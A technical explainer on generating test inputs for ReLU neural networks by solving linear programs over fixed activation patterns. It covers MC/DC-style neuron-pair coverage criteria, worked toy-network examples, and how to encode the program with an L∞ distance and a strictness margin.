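# Generating test inputs for neural networks by linear programming over fixed activation patterns

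## ReLU networks, activation patterns and linear programs

Engineers test a neural network much as they test other software, by running it on chosen inputs and checking the outputs. Choosing the inputs is the difficult part. An image classifier can take tens of thousands of pixel values, so a tester who draws inputs at random may wait a very long time for an informative one.

Linear programming is a more deliberate way to generate test inputs. The tester starts from a seed, an input whose correct label is known. For that input, each unit in the network is either on or off. The tester keeps these states except for one or two, which must switch, and a solver finds the nearest input that meets these constraints. An image that has hardly changed should keep its label, so if the network labels the new image differently, it has probably made a mistake.

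The method depends on the network having a particular kind of unit, and on some fairly elementary algebra that follows from it.

### Units that switch on and off

A feedforward neural network is a chain of layers. The first layer holds the input, the last holds one score for each possible label, and the layers between them are hidden. Every neuron after the input layer computes a weighted sum of the values in the layer before it and adds a constant, the bias. A hidden neuron then passes the result through an activation function before the next layer uses it. Sun, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Testing Deep Neural Networks*, write u for the value before the activation function and v for the value after it. For neuron l of layer k:

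u(k,l) = b(k,l) + Σₕ w(k−1,h,l) · v(k−1,h)

v(k,l) = u(k,l) if u(k,l) ≥ 0, and 0 otherwise

Training sets the weights w and the biases b, and the tester does not change them. The second line is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Output neurons have no ReLU, and the network's label for an input is the position of the largest output.

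A hidden neuron is active for an input when its u is zero or more. An input's activation pattern records whether each hidden neuron is active. All the inputs that share one pattern form a linear region.

On such a region the network is affine, meaning that every output is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. Throughout the region, each hidden neuron follows one fixed linear rule, which is v = u if the pattern has it active and v = 0 if inactive. The first hidden layer's u values are affine in the input by definition, so its v values are affine too. The second layer takes weighted sums of those, which are again affine, and the argument repeats up to the output.

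Each entry in the pattern constrains an affine expression in the input to be either at least zero or below zero, which confines the input to one side of a flat boundary. The region for a pattern is the intersection of these half-spaces. It is therefore convex, meaning that a straight line between any two of its points stays inside it.

### A network small enough to work by hand

Sun and colleagues illustrate their definitions with a toy network that has two inputs, here a and b, and two hidden layers of three neurons. All biases are zero. Counting the input as layer 1, and writing u21 for the pre-activation of neuron 1 in layer 2, the first hidden layer is

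u21 = 4a + b, u22 = −2b, u23 = −a + b

and the second is

u31 = 2·v21 − 7·v22 + v23

u32 = 3·v21 + 6·v22 − 5·v23

u33 = −v21 + 4·v22 + 9·v23

Two output neurons follow, but activation patterns include only hidden neurons, so the worked examples can omit them. For the input (0.1, 0), the values are as follows.

| Neuron | u | v | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | active |
| 2,2 | 0 | 0 | active |
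| 2,3 | −0.1 | 0 | inactive |
| 3,1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | active |
| 3,2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | active |
| 3,3 | −0.4 | 0 | inactive |

Neuron 2,2 counts as active even though its input is exactly zero, because Sun and colleagues give a neuron a positive sign whenever u and v are equal.

Under this pattern, neuron 2,3 outputs 0 and the other two second-layer neurons output their inputs unchanged. Substitution then gives u31 = 8a + 16b, u32 = 12a − 9b and u33 = −4a − 9b, and these formulas hold at every input with this pattern. The pattern imposes six conditions, one per hidden neuron, but four are redundant. The other two define a thin wedge where −4a/9 < b ≤ 0. The seed (0.1, 0) lies on the wedge's upper edge, so any increase in b switches neuron 2,2 off.

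The same weights give a different function in the region around (0, −1). Only neuron 2,2 is active in the first hidden layer there, and u31 = 14b, which does not depend on a. The network as a whole is therefore piecewise affine. Halfway between the two inputs, at (0.05, −0.5), u31 is −7, whereas a function that was affine everywhere would give −6.6, the average of 0.8 and −14.

### Why a fixed pattern makes the search easy

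A linear program (LP) is the problem of minimising a linear quantity subject to linear equalities and inequalities. Suppose a tester wants the smallest a, within the wedge just described, at which u31 reaches 1. The LP is to minimise a subject to 8a + 16b ≥ 1, b ≤ 0 and 4a + 9b ≥ 0. (The last constraint includes the wedge's lower edge, which strictly belongs to the next region.) The solution is a = 0.125 and b = 0, a corner of the permitted set. Real programs of this kind have hundreds of variables and thousands of constraints but the same convex geometry, and known algorithms solve any LP in time polynomial in its size.

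Without a fixed activation pattern, the set of permitted points may not be convex. *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints* (Bastani, Vytiniotis and colleagues, 2016) writes each ReLU as a choice between two cases, where either u is negative and v = 0, or u is at least zero and v = u. Joining convex conditions with "and" keeps the set convex, but joining them with "or" may not. For example, the points of the plane where x ≥ 0 or y ≥ 0 do not form a convex set, because a line between two of them can pass through the quarter where both coordinates are negative. An exact search has to account for up to 2ⁿ cases for n neurons. *Concolic Testing for Deep Neural Networks* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2018) classifies the general question of whether any set of tests can meet a given requirement as NP-complete, which means that no known algorithm answers it quickly in every case.

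Running the network on a seed determines whether each ReLU is active or inactive. For each ReLU, Bastani and colleagues keep only the condition that the seed satisfies, which leaves a list of linear conditions that must all hold. A test generator can also reverse a neuron's condition to switch it between active and inactive. The reversed condition is also linear, so the problem is still an LP, although it may now have no solution.

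Fixing the activation pattern makes the search space smaller. Any input the solver returns is a real input with the required pattern, but a closer input that serves the same purpose may lie in another region. If the LP has no solution, a suitable input may still exist elsewhere. Sun and colleagues' guarantee that the LP approach will return an input pair "as long as one exists" therefore applies only to the pattern that the program encodes.

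### Patterns as execution paths

Software testers face a similar problem, because a program with many if-statements can run in many ways. The sequence of branches taken in one run is its execution path. In the lecture slides *Testing Deep Neural Networks*, Huang shows the parallel by writing a neuron as a few lines of code. A loop adds up the weighted inputs to get u, v starts at zero, and an if-statement copies u into v when u is positive. Each ReLU is therefore a branch, and one activation pattern corresponds to one path through the code.

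The LP then serves the same purpose as symbolic execution does for ordinary programs. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) defines symbolic execution as analysing a program to determine which inputs cause each part of it to execute. In practice, a tool writes the conditions along a path as constraints and passes them to a solver. Concolic testing alternates this with concrete runs, which help determine which path to analyse next.

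A tester could cover every pattern in the toy network. Its six hidden neurons allow 64 combinations of on and off, but working through the inequalities by hand shows that only 12 of them occupy any area of the plane, and a thirteenth occurs only at the point (0, 0). Many combinations are impossible because their inequalities contradict each other. For example, no input switches only neuron 3,1 and keeps every other state that (0.1, 0) produces.

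For networks of practical size, Huang puts the number of activation patterns at 2 to the power of more than 10,000. That figure counts all conceivable combinations, and the toy network shows that the patterns that occur can be far fewer. Listing them still seems impractical, and in the concolic paper Sun and colleagues call a test suite that covers all activation patterns intractable.

Even one test per region would leave much unchecked, because an affine function can favour one label in one part of a region and another label elsewhere in it. Huang equates traversing all the patterns with formal verification, which is right only if the check at each pattern covers the whole linear region. Testers therefore aim for less than full verification and use a coverage criterion to specify which switches, in which combinations, the tests must exercise.

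### Where the method comes from

Bastani and colleagues instead wanted to measure robustness, which is how far an input must move before it becomes an adversarial example. An adversarial example is an input close to a correctly labelled one that the network labels differently. The exact calculation was intractable, so they searched only the linear region containing the seed and solved an LP there. They chose this region partly because earlier work had traced adversarial examples to the linear behaviour of networks, which suggested that the region around the seed was a good place to look for them.

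In March 2018 Youcheng Sun, Xiaowei Huang and Daniel Kroening, of the universities of Oxford and Liverpool, released the first version of *Testing Deep Neural Networks*, which applied the same kind of restriction to coverage. Its method solves an LP to find an input that makes particular neurons change state, and only then checks whether the label has changed. DeepCover implements this approach. Two months later the concolic paper introduced a second tool, DeepConcolic, which accepts several kinds of coverage requirement in one logical language and uses concrete runs to choose which seed and which requirement to try next.

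A 2019 revision of the March paper added three co-authors from the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, a British government body: James Sharp, Matthew Hill and Rob Ashmore. It also added a search that follows the network's gradient (the direction in which its output changes fastest), for networks too large for an LP solver. The attribution of the encoding is circular, since the concolic paper credits the March paper for it and the revision credits the concolic paper.

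*Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025), a survey of the field, credits the concolic work with pioneering the use of the technique on neural networks. It also finds that concolic methods still focus on neuron activation, which it judges a "relatively shallow representation" of what a network does.

### The ten-network study

Much of the evidence about the method comes from one experiment in *Testing Deep Neural Networks*. Sun and colleagues randomly generated ten network architectures and trained each to recognise handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection of small greyscale images. All ten are fully connected, meaning every neuron receives input from every neuron in the previous layer. They have three to five hidden layers of 21 to 99 neurons each. The smallest network has 152 hidden neurons, in layers of 67, 22 and 63, and the largest has 378 in five layers.

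Each network takes 784 inputs, one per pixel of a 28 by 28 image, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Every network reached at least 97.0% accuracy on the validation images, which is respectable but somewhat below the accuracy of a good MNIST classifier. The network that Bastani and colleagues tested on the same digits scored 99.08%.

The experimenters generated tests for every network under four coverage criteria, using pairs of single neurons in adjacent layers. Every LP minimised the L∞ distance between the seed and the new input, which is the largest change made to any one pixel. They recorded how much of each criterion the tests covered and what share of the test pairs were adversarial examples. They ran the whole experiment on a MacBook Pro with a 2.5 GHz Intel Core i5 processor and 8 GB of memory.

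The use of a laptop counts in the method's favour, because it shows that the linear programs need little computation at this scale. The main reason for caution is that the paper's linear programming results come entirely from ten small digit classifiers. The paper also tests a convolutional network for small colour photographs (the CIFAR-10 collection) and VGG16, a large classifier trained on the ImageNet photographs, but the gradient search generated the inputs for those tests.

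## Choosing what the tests must cover

Before writing a linear program, the tester must decide which neurons the new input should switch. A coverage criterion turns this decision into a list of test requirements, and coverage is the share of the list that the test suite meets. The calculation uses only the inputs and the neuron values they produce, so a suite can reach 100% coverage even if the network mislabels its inputs.

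### Neuron coverage

The simplest criterion, neuron coverage, requires each hidden neuron to be active in at least one test. Usman, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks*, trace it to DeepXplore, a testing tool from 2017. They liken it to statement coverage in ordinary software, where the tests must run every statement at least once.

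100% neuron coverage is easy to achieve. Two inputs are enough in the toy network from the previous section. The input (0, −1) activates neurons 2,2; 3,2; and 3,3, and the input (0, 1) activates neurons 2,1; 2,3; 3,1; and 3,3.

Sun and colleagues showed in 2018 that high neuron coverage is almost as easy to achieve on trained networks. For each of their ten digit classifiers, they picked 25 images at random from the MNIST test set. They replaced every pixel value of exactly zero with a random value between 0 and 0.1, which adds a faint speckle to the black background. The 25 images reached almost 100% neuron coverage on all ten networks but produced no adversarial examples.

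A tester can make the criterion harder to satisfy by requiring each neuron to exceed a threshold above zero. When Usman and colleagues ran the 10,000 MNIST test images through LeNet-1, a small convolutional network, coverage was 100% at a threshold of 0 and 23.81% at 0.75. But the choice of threshold is rather arbitrary, and the criterion still treats each neuron in isolation.

### The rule from avionics

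Software engineers use a stricter rule, modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), for code whose failure could kill people. A decision is a true-or-false expression that determines what a program does next, and conditions are the simpler expressions that make it up. The tests must make every condition both true and false, and must show that each one can change the decision on its own. DO-178C, a safety standard for aircraft software, requires MC/DC.

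*Structural Test Coverage Criteria for Deep Neural Networks*, the 2019 journal version of the March 2018 paper by Sun, Huang and colleagues, gives the decision ((a > 3) or (b = 0)) and (c ≠ 4) as an example. Four test cases are enough for it.

| Case | a > 3 | b = 0 | c ≠ 4 | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | false | true | false | false |
| 2 | true | false | true | true |
| 3 | false | false | true | false |
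| 4 | false | true | true | true |

Across cases 1 and 2, each condition is true once and false once, and so is the decision. But all three conditions change between these cases, so the tester cannot tell which one changed the decision. Cases 2 and 3 differ only in whether a > 3, and the decision changes, which isolates the effect of that condition. Similarly, cases 3 and 4 isolate b = 0, and cases 1 and 4 isolate c ≠ 4. Exhaustive testing would need all eight combinations.

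### Four criteria for neuron pairs

Sun and colleagues treat each neuron as a decision and the neurons in the previous layer as its conditions, because its value depends on theirs. They also rely on the claim that deeper neurons represent more complex attributes of the input, and conclude that the tests should cover how simpler features affect more complex ones. A neuron pair consists of one condition neuron, in layer k, and one decision neuron, in layer k+1.

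A Boolean condition can change in only one way, but a neuron can change in two. It can change sign, meaning that it switches between active and inactive, or it can keep its sign while its value changes significantly. Each neuron in a pair can change in either way, which gives four criteria. Two inputs cover the pair under a criterion if they meet every entry in that criterion's row.

| Criterion | Condition neuron | Other neurons in layer k | Decision neuron |
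|---|---|---|---|
| SS | changes sign | keep their signs | changes sign |
| SV | changes sign | keep their signs | keeps its sign, changes value |
| VS | keeps its sign, changes value | keep their signs | changes sign |
| VV | keeps its sign, changes value | keep their signs | keeps its sign, changes value |

These are the 2019 definitions. The 2018 text calls VS and VV "DS" and "DV", where D stands for the distance between two sets of values for the whole layer. It also lets an SV decision neuron change sign, and its printed definition of SS omits the negation that keeps the other condition neurons fixed.

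The tester supplies a value function that defines which changes in a neuron's value are significant. The function can require an absolute change, |u[x1] − u[x2]| ≥ d, where u[x] is the neuron's pre-activation value for input x. It can instead require a relative change, with u[x1]/u[x2] above d or below 1/d, or only that u[x2] exceed some bound. In their experiments, Sun and colleagues required u[x2]/u[x1] to be at least 2 for the decision neuron under SV and at least 5 under VV, and they describe these thresholds as empirical choices. They left the condition neuron's function unspecified under VS and VV, partly to save time.

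### The criteria on the toy network

Six inputs are enough to illustrate all four criteria. The table gives the pre-activation values, recomputed from the weights. A neuron is active when its entry is zero or more.

| Input | u21 | u22 | u23 | u31 | u32 | u33 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0) | 0.4 | 0 | −0.1 | 0.8 | 1.2 | −0.4 |
| (0, −1) | −1 | 2 | −1 | −14 | 12 | 8 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | −2 | 1 | 3 | −2 | 8 |
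| (0.1, 0.1) | 0.5 | −0.2 | 0 | 1 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| (0.1, −0.1) | 0.3 | 0.2 | −0.2 | −0.8 | 2.1 | 0.5 |
| (0.1, 0.5) | 0.9 | −1 | 0.4 | 2.2 | 0.7 | 2.7 |

When the input changes from (0.1, 0) to (0, −1), neuron 2,1 switches off, while 2,2 stays active and 2,3 stays inactive. In the next layer, neuron 3,1 switches off and neuron 3,3 switches on. The two inputs therefore SS-cover the pairs (2,1; 3,1) and (2,1; 3,3).

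Sun and colleagues say that SS coverage provides evidence that the condition neuron independently affects the decision neuron, but their own example shows how weak that evidence can be. Since u31 = 2·v21 − 7·v22 + v23, switching off neuron 2,1 lowers u31 by only 0.8, from 0.8 to 0, and at 0 the neuron still counts as active. The remaining drop of 14 comes from neuron 2,2, which keeps its sign while its value rises from 0 to 2. MC/DC keeps the other conditions fixed, whereas SS coverage fixes only their signs. Sun and colleagues explain in the 2018 text that they chose these inputs for easy arithmetic and that the generation algorithms find much better pairs. Keeping the new input close to the seed limits how much the other neurons' values can change, but does not keep them constant.

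**SV.** Between (0, −1) and (0.1, −0.1), neuron 2,1 again switches alone. Neuron 3,2 stays active, but its value differs by a factor of 12/2.1, or about 5.71. If that factor satisfies the value function, the inputs SV-cover the pair (2,1; 3,2). The order of the inputs matters if the function requires the value to grow, as in the experiments. The tester may take them in either order when measuring coverage, so going from (0.1, −0.1) to (0, −1) meets a threshold of 2.

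The paper's table wrongly marks neuron 3,3 as changing sign between these two inputs. Its value goes from 8 to 0.5, so it is active for both. A reader who trusted the mark would count the inputs as an SS test of the pair (2,1; 3,3).

The pre-activation value of neuron 3,1 is −0.8 for one input and −14 for the other. These values differ by a factor of 17.5, so the inputs also SV-cover the pair (2,1; 3,1) at a threshold of 2. But the neuron outputs zero both times, so the change does not affect later layers. A tester can exclude such cases with a value function that compares v instead of u, or that also requires the decision neuron to be active.

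**VS.** Between inputs (0, 1) and (0.1, 0.1), no neuron in the first hidden layer changes sign, although neuron 2,3 falls to exactly 0, which still counts as active. Neuron 3,3 goes from 8 to −0.5 and switches off. Neuron 2,1 falls from 1 to 0.5, so the inputs VS-cover the pair (2,1; 3,3) if the value function treats halving as significant.

The inputs (0, 1) and (0.1, 0.5) illustrate **VV coverage**. All neurons in the first hidden layer again keep their signs. Neuron 3,3 stays active while its value falls from 8 to 2.7, a factor of about 2.96. Neuron 2,3 falls from 1 to 0.4, so with suitable value functions the inputs VV-cover the pair (2,3; 3,3). This example would not meet the threshold of 5 used in the experiments.

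### The coverage formula and the number of requirements

For a criterion f, a test suite T and a set O of neuron pairs, coverage is

M = |{α ∈ O : some x1, x2 in T cover α under f}| / |O|

The toy network has nine pairs of hidden neurons. An SS test needs two inputs whose patterns in the first hidden layer differ in exactly one neuron. Among the six inputs in the table, only (0, −1) with (0.1, 0) and (0, −1) with (0.1, −0.1) qualify. The first combination covers two neuron pairs, but the second covers none because no neuron in the next layer changes sign. The suite therefore has SS coverage of 2/9, or 22%, even though its neuron coverage is 100%. Suitable inputs exist for all nine pairs, as can be shown by working through the linear regions by hand, so the low score is due to the choice of inputs and not the network.

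In a fully connected network, the number of pairs is the sum of the products of adjacent layer sizes. The tenth network in the study has hidden layers of 76, 55, 74, 98 and 75 neurons and an output layer of 10, which gives

76·55 + 55·74 + 74·98 + 98·75 + 75·10 = 23,602

Its SS tests covered 20,459 of these pairs, or 86.7%. The count excludes pairs whose condition neuron is an input pixel, which would add 784·76 = 59,584 requirements. Sun and colleagues kept those pairs separate because the input layer could contribute a disproportionate share of the covered pairs.

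The count includes the ten output neurons as decision neurons. They have no ReLU, so their sign cannot strictly be defined as active or inactive, and presumably the sign of the score is used instead. In the concolic paper, Sun and colleagues avoid this problem by stopping at the last hidden layer, which would leave 22,852 pairs in this network. A tester can also shorten the list by keeping only the pairs with the largest connecting weights.

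### Which criteria are stronger

Criterion A is "weaker than" criterion B if every test suite that reaches 100% on B also reaches 100% on A. Condition coverage and decision coverage are both weaker than MC/DC.

Neuron coverage is weaker than SS coverage, and the proof is short. Take a suite with full SS coverage and pick any hidden neuron. Another layer follows it, so it is the condition neuron in at least one pair. The suite contains two inputs that cover that pair, and the neuron has different signs for them. It must therefore be active for one of them, which meets its requirement under neuron coverage. This holds for every hidden neuron, so neuron coverage is 100%. (Sun and colleagues prove the result using the neuron as a decision neuron, which works for the first hidden layer only if the input pixels count as condition neurons.)

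Full neuron coverage does not imply full SS coverage. The inputs (0, −1) and (0, 1) give the toy network full neuron coverage, but all three neurons in its first hidden layer switch on or off between the two inputs, so SS coverage is zero.

The same proof works for SV, where the condition neuron also switches. Under VS only the decision neuron switches, so full VS coverage guarantees neuron coverage only for neurons that serve as decisions. VV coverage doesn't guarantee neuron coverage for any neuron unless the value function ensures it. The threshold used in the experiments doesn't ensure it, because a neuron that is always inactive can meet the threshold by going from −1 to −5.

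Safety coverage is at the other end of the order and requires a test in every linear region. It is stronger than SS coverage, provided that the list of pairs to cover excludes those that no inputs could cover. If two inputs SS-cover a pair, a suite with full safety coverage contains a test from each of their regions. These tests have the same signs as the two inputs, so they cover the pair too. The drawback of safety coverage is the enormous number of regions.

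Sun and colleagues also place several refinements of neuron coverage below their own criteria:

- Neuron boundary coverage requires a neuron to go beyond the range of values it took on the training data. For simplicity, their comparison uses only the upper bound.
- Multisection coverage divides that range into equal sections and requires a test in each.
- Top neuron coverage requires each neuron to be among the most active in its layer at least once.

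These results depend on "a suitable value function". For example, if SV's value function requires the decision neuron to exceed its training maximum, full SV coverage pushes every decision neuron past that maximum. The doubling rule used in the experiments does not guarantee this, so the claim that the older criteria are special cases of the new ones does not apply to the reported scores.

The order also doesn't apply to partial coverage, which is what testers usually get. Only two of the ten networks reached 100% SS coverage. The order is still useful for deciding how demanding the tests should be. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* cites a proposal to match such criteria to automotive safety integrity levels (the grades of risk that carmakers assign to components), as carmakers already do with statement coverage and MC/DC.

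### Groups of neurons

The 2019 definitions apply to groups of one or more neurons, which Sun and colleagues call features. A feature changes or keeps its sign only if all its neurons do the same. If only some of them change sign, the inputs do not count toward coverage.

For SS coverage, every neuron in the condition and decision groups must change sign, while all other neurons in the condition group's layer keep their signs. In the toy network, every neuron in the first hidden layer changes sign between inputs (0, −1) and (0, 1), as do neurons 3,1 and 3,2. If the tester treats the first hidden layer as one group and those two neurons as another, these inputs SS-cover the pair of groups, although they cover no pair of single neurons. For value changes, the value function can measure the distance between two lists of neuron values or compare neurons within a group.

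Groups are useful in convolutional networks, whose layers consist of feature maps, sets of neurons that apply the same small filter at different places in the image. Treating each feature map as a group makes the list of pairs far shorter than a list of neuron pairs. However, covering a pair of groups gives less detailed information, because it does not identify which neuron in one group affected which neuron in the other. Sun and colleagues describe pairs of single neurons, the kind used in the ten-network study, as the most difficult case for test generation.

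### Writing other requirements as formulas

DeepCover has a separate procedure for each of its criteria, whereas DeepConcolic's logical language lets one algorithm handle many criteria. Sun and colleagues base this language on quantified linear arithmetic over the rationals.

The language's basic expressions are sums and differences of neuron values multiplied by constants. The tester compares these expressions with zero and combines the comparisons using "and" or "not". The tester can also count how many comparisons in a set are true, for example to require that "this neuron is among the ten most active in its layer". Each formula begins with a quantifier over one or two inputs, usually "there exists". If u and v are a neuron's values before and after the activation function, the neuron is active when u = v and inactive when u < v, so the same comparisons can describe activation patterns.

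The main criteria then become sets of formulas:

- **Neuron coverage**, for each hidden neuron: there exists x such that u[x] = v[x].
- **SS coverage**, for each neuron pair: there exist x1 and x2 that differ in the state of the condition neuron and of the decision neuron, and agree on every other neuron in the condition neuron's layer.
- **Neuron boundary coverage**, for each hidden neuron with upper bound h and lower bound l: there exists x such that u[x] − h > 0, and, as a separate requirement, there exists x such that u[x] − l < 0.
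- **Lipschitz coverage**, for each small region X of the input space: there exist x1 and x2 in X such that ‖N(x1) − N(x2)‖ − c·‖x1 − x2‖ > 0, where N(x) is the network's output.

Lipschitz coverage tests how sensitive the network is to changes in its input. It requires two inputs in a region whose outputs differ by more than c times the difference between the inputs. Such a pair proves that c is too small to be a Lipschitz constant for that region. The published formula uses the input layer's values where it evidently should use the output's, so no inputs could satisfy it as printed for any c of 1 or more.

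The distance between inputs has to be linear too. The L∞ distance qualifies because two linear inequalities per coordinate can require that no coordinate changes by more than q. Euclidean distance does not qualify because it involves squares.

Some requirements can be written down but not met. For example, some Lipschitz requirements contradict the network's behaviour, so full coverage is typically impossible. Checking whether an existing suite meets a formula is much easier, and takes time polynomial in the size of the suite.

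### What speaks for each criterion

Usman and colleagues measured how well standard test sets cover five networks. Three are LeNets that classify MNIST digits, and a fourth, ResNet20, classifies CIFAR-10 photographs. The fifth, TinyTaxiNet, estimates an aircraft's position and heading relative to a runway's centre line. The figures are percentages, and the neuron coverage threshold is zero.

| Criterion | LeNet-1 | LeNet-4 | LeNet-5 | ResNet20 | TinyTaxiNet |
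|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron | 100.00 | 90.58 | 96.12 | 100.00 | 67.65 |
| SS | 5.77 | 44.17 | 10.62 | 24.66 | 27.60 |
| SV | 63.46 | 35.68 | 8.40 | 51.58 | 28.65 |
| VS | 23.08 | 58.20 | 13.71 | 52.20 | 41.67 |
| VV | 100.00 | 67.21 | 15.23 | 99.63 | 46.88 |

They kept the calculation manageable by generalising the four pair criteria from single neurons to feature maps, so these scores are not directly comparable with those of the ten-network study.

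Neuron coverage takes little compute to measure, because it needs only one run per input and no pairing of tests. It is a sensible minimum requirement, since if no test activates a neuron, either the suite has a gap or the neuron does nothing useful. Usman and colleagues suggest pruning neurons that tests never cover. Once a suite meets this minimum, neuron coverage hardly helps distinguish a good suite from a poor one.

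SS is the criterion most similar to MC/DC, which may help when making a case to a certification body. On three of the five networks, ordinary test data satisfy SS less than any other criterion. Two natural images probably switch many neurons at once, but SS allows only one neuron or group to switch in the condition layer. This is a good reason to generate tests deliberately, and the linear programs in the ten-network study reached 86.7% to 100% SS coverage.

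SV extends SS to effects that do not switch the decision neuron. Sun and colleagues argue that such effects matter because the label depends on the values in the last hidden layer, not only their signs. In the ten-network study, however, SV tests had the lowest adversarial rate of the four criteria on every network, between 2.4% and 6.7%. SV therefore looks like the least productive choice for a tester who mainly wants adversarial examples, at least at a threshold of 2. These rates do not show whether coverage under any of the criteria predicts faults.

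VS exercises cases that SS misses, where a decision neuron switches although no neuron in the layer before it does. It also needed far fewer tests in the experiments, which set no value function for the condition neuron. Without that function, any inputs that cover one neuron pair also cover every other pair with the same decision neuron. The tenth network therefore needed 312 VS tests, one per decision neuron, while its SS suite contained 20,459. Specifying a value function makes the criterion more informative but loses much of this reduction in tests.

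VV shares this advantage, and it had the highest adversarial rate of the four criteria on five of the ten networks. It also depends most on the tester's judgement, because both of its changes are changes of value. On all five networks that Usman and colleagues measured, the standard test sets covered VV better than the other three criteria, so a high VV score means little unless the reader knows which value functions were used.

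Neuron boundary coverage requires tests that produce neuron values outside the range seen in training. Standard test sets rarely produce such values, and on the same five networks they covered between 0.58% and 5.55% of the requirements. In the concolic paper, Sun and colleagues report that DeepConcolic's coverage was also limited.

Lipschitz coverage suits a tester who cares more about the network's sensitivity to input changes than about particular neurons. For the first MNIST image tested, a million random pairs of inputs gave a Lipschitz constant no larger than 3.23, while DeepConcolic reached 10.38 using a search that does not involve linear programming.

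## Writing the linear program

Given a requirement and a seed, the tester can copy most of the linear program from the network. The running example uses the toy network with the seed (0.1, 0) and the SS requirement for the pair (2,1; 3,1). Both neurons in the pair are active at the seed, so both must switch off, while neurons 2,2 and 2,3 must keep their states.

### Turning neurons into constraints

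The linear program has one variable for each coordinate of the new input. That makes 784 variables for an MNIST classifier and two, a and b, for the toy network. Sun and colleagues add two variables per neuron, u and v, for its values before and after the ReLU.

The program then includes the network's equation for each neuron, which sets u equal to the bias plus a weighted sum of the v's in the previous layer. The weights and bias are constants, so the equation is linear in the variables. For the first hidden layer, the v's are the input coordinates.

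Only the ReLU is non-linear. A course notebook, *adversarial dnn and ilp*, contains the same equations without a fixed activation pattern, written for the commercial solver Gurobi. It sets each neuron's output equal to max(u, 0), with a warning that this isn't a linear operation and that the line works only because Gurobi can convert it internally. Fixing the pattern removes the max. Each hidden neuron gets one of two sets of constraints, depending on its required state:

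- **active:** u ≥ 0 and v = u
- **inactive:** u < 0 and v = 0

Sun and colleagues say that their method also works with max-pooling layers, which pass on the largest of a few neighbouring values. One way to encode such a layer is to find which neighbour has the largest value at the seed, then constrain the output to equal that neighbour's value and the other values to be no larger.

### Which states to copy and which to reverse

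For an SS requirement with its condition neuron in layer k, the tester assigns the states as follows:

- In the hidden layers before k, every neuron keeps its state from the seed.
- In layer k, the condition neuron's state is reversed and the others keep theirs.
- In layer k+1, only the decision neuron appears, with its state reversed.

The program omits the other neurons in layer k+1 and all deeper layers, because they cannot affect the decision neuron. The new input can therefore switch any of these neurons on or off and change the network's label.

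In the concolic paper, Sun and colleagues say that the other neurons in layer k keep their signs, but their formula for the new pattern copies only the layers before k. A linear program that followed the formula literally would be incomplete, because the decision neuron's equation uses every v in layer k, and a neuron without a fixed state has no linear rule for its v.

SS coverage doesn't require the layers before k to keep their states, so for a pair deep in the network, copying those states can exclude inputs closer to the seed. When the condition neuron is in the first hidden layer, as in the running example, there are no earlier hidden layers to copy, so the program includes every input that can SS-cover the pair with this seed.

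Two of the criteria for single neurons need fewer constraints. For neuron coverage, the tester copies the layers before k and requires the target neuron to be active, but doesn't constrain the rest of its layer. For neuron boundary coverage, u must rise above the neuron's upper bound or fall below its lower bound, and Sun and colleagues choose whichever bound the seed is closer to crossing.

The last constraints keep each input within its allowed range. For a greyscale image scaled to [0, 1], they are 0 ≤ x ≤ 1 for every pixel. Without them, the solver could return a negative pixel value.

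The input range can also determine whether a solution exists. The toy network accepts any real numbers, but suppose a and b had to lie between 0 and 1. Neuron 2,2 stays active only if b ≤ 0, so b would have to be 0. With neuron 2,1 off, neuron 3,1 would then receive exactly 0, which counts as active, so no input could meet the requirement.

### Making the distance linear

The L∞ distance involves a maximum and absolute values, neither of which is linear, but one extra variable, t, replaces both. For a new input x and a seed s, the program minimises t subject to two inequalities for each coordinate i:

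xᵢ − sᵢ ≤ t

sᵢ − xᵢ ≤ t

Together, the two inequalities ensure that coordinate i changes by at most t in either direction. So t must be at least as large as the largest change, and minimising t makes the two equal. An MNIST program needs 1,568 of these inequalities, two per pixel.

This works because an upper limit on the largest change is a list of conditions that must all hold. A lower limit would require at least one coordinate to move far enough, and a single LP can't express that "or" condition.

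If one pixel has to change by t, every other pixel can change by up to t without increasing the objective. Several inputs may therefore tie for the smallest distance, and the solver can return any of them.

### The example in full

The complete program for the running example is below.

```
minimise t

distance:      a − 0.1 ≤ t      0.1 − a ≤ t
               b ≤ t            −b ≤ t

neuron 2,1:    u21 = 4a + b     u21 < 0     v21 = 0      (switched off)
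neuron 2,2:    u22 = −2b        u22 ≥ 0     v22 = u22    (kept active)
neuron 2,3:    u23 = −a + b     u23 < 0     v23 = 0      (kept inactive)

neuron 3,1:    u31 = 2·v21 − 7·v22 + v23
               u31 < 0                                   (switched off)
```

Since v21 and v23 are zero and v22 is −2b, the decision neuron's equation becomes u31 = 14b. The neuron constraints reduce to four inequalities in a and b:

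4a + b < 0, b ≤ 0, b < a, 14b < 0

This is small enough to solve by hand. If neither coordinate moves by more than t, then a is at least 0.1 − t and b is at least −t. So 4a + b is at least 4(0.1 − t) − t, which is 0.4 − 5t. It can be negative only if t is greater than 0.08.

At t = 0.08 the best point is (0.02, −0.08), where 4a + b is exactly zero. Neuron 2,1 still counts as active there, so the point doesn't meet the requirement. Any t slightly above 0.08 works, and the other three inequalities hold with slack near this point. The distance can therefore be arbitrarily close to 0.08 but not equal to it.

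### Why the program needs a margin

The strict inequality 4a + b < 0 leaves the problem without a minimum, because for any permitted input, another lies slightly closer to the seed. Linear programming solvers avoid this by accepting only ≤, ≥ and =, which include the boundary. If the tester enters u21 ≤ 0, the solver returns (0.02, −0.08), which does not switch the neuron.

The remedy is to replace u < 0 with u ≤ −m, where m is a small positive margin. Sun and colleagues write u < 0 in both papers, so a reader who implements their equations has to add the margin.

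With a margin of 0.001 on neuron 2,1, the condition becomes 0.4 − 5t ≤ −0.001. The smallest distance is then 0.0802, at the input (0.0198, −0.0802). Running the network on this input confirms the result.

| Neuron | u at the seed | u at the new input | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,1 | 0.4 | −0.001 | switches off |
| 2,2 | 0 | 0.1604 | stays active |
| 2,3 | −0.1 | −0.1 | stays inactive |
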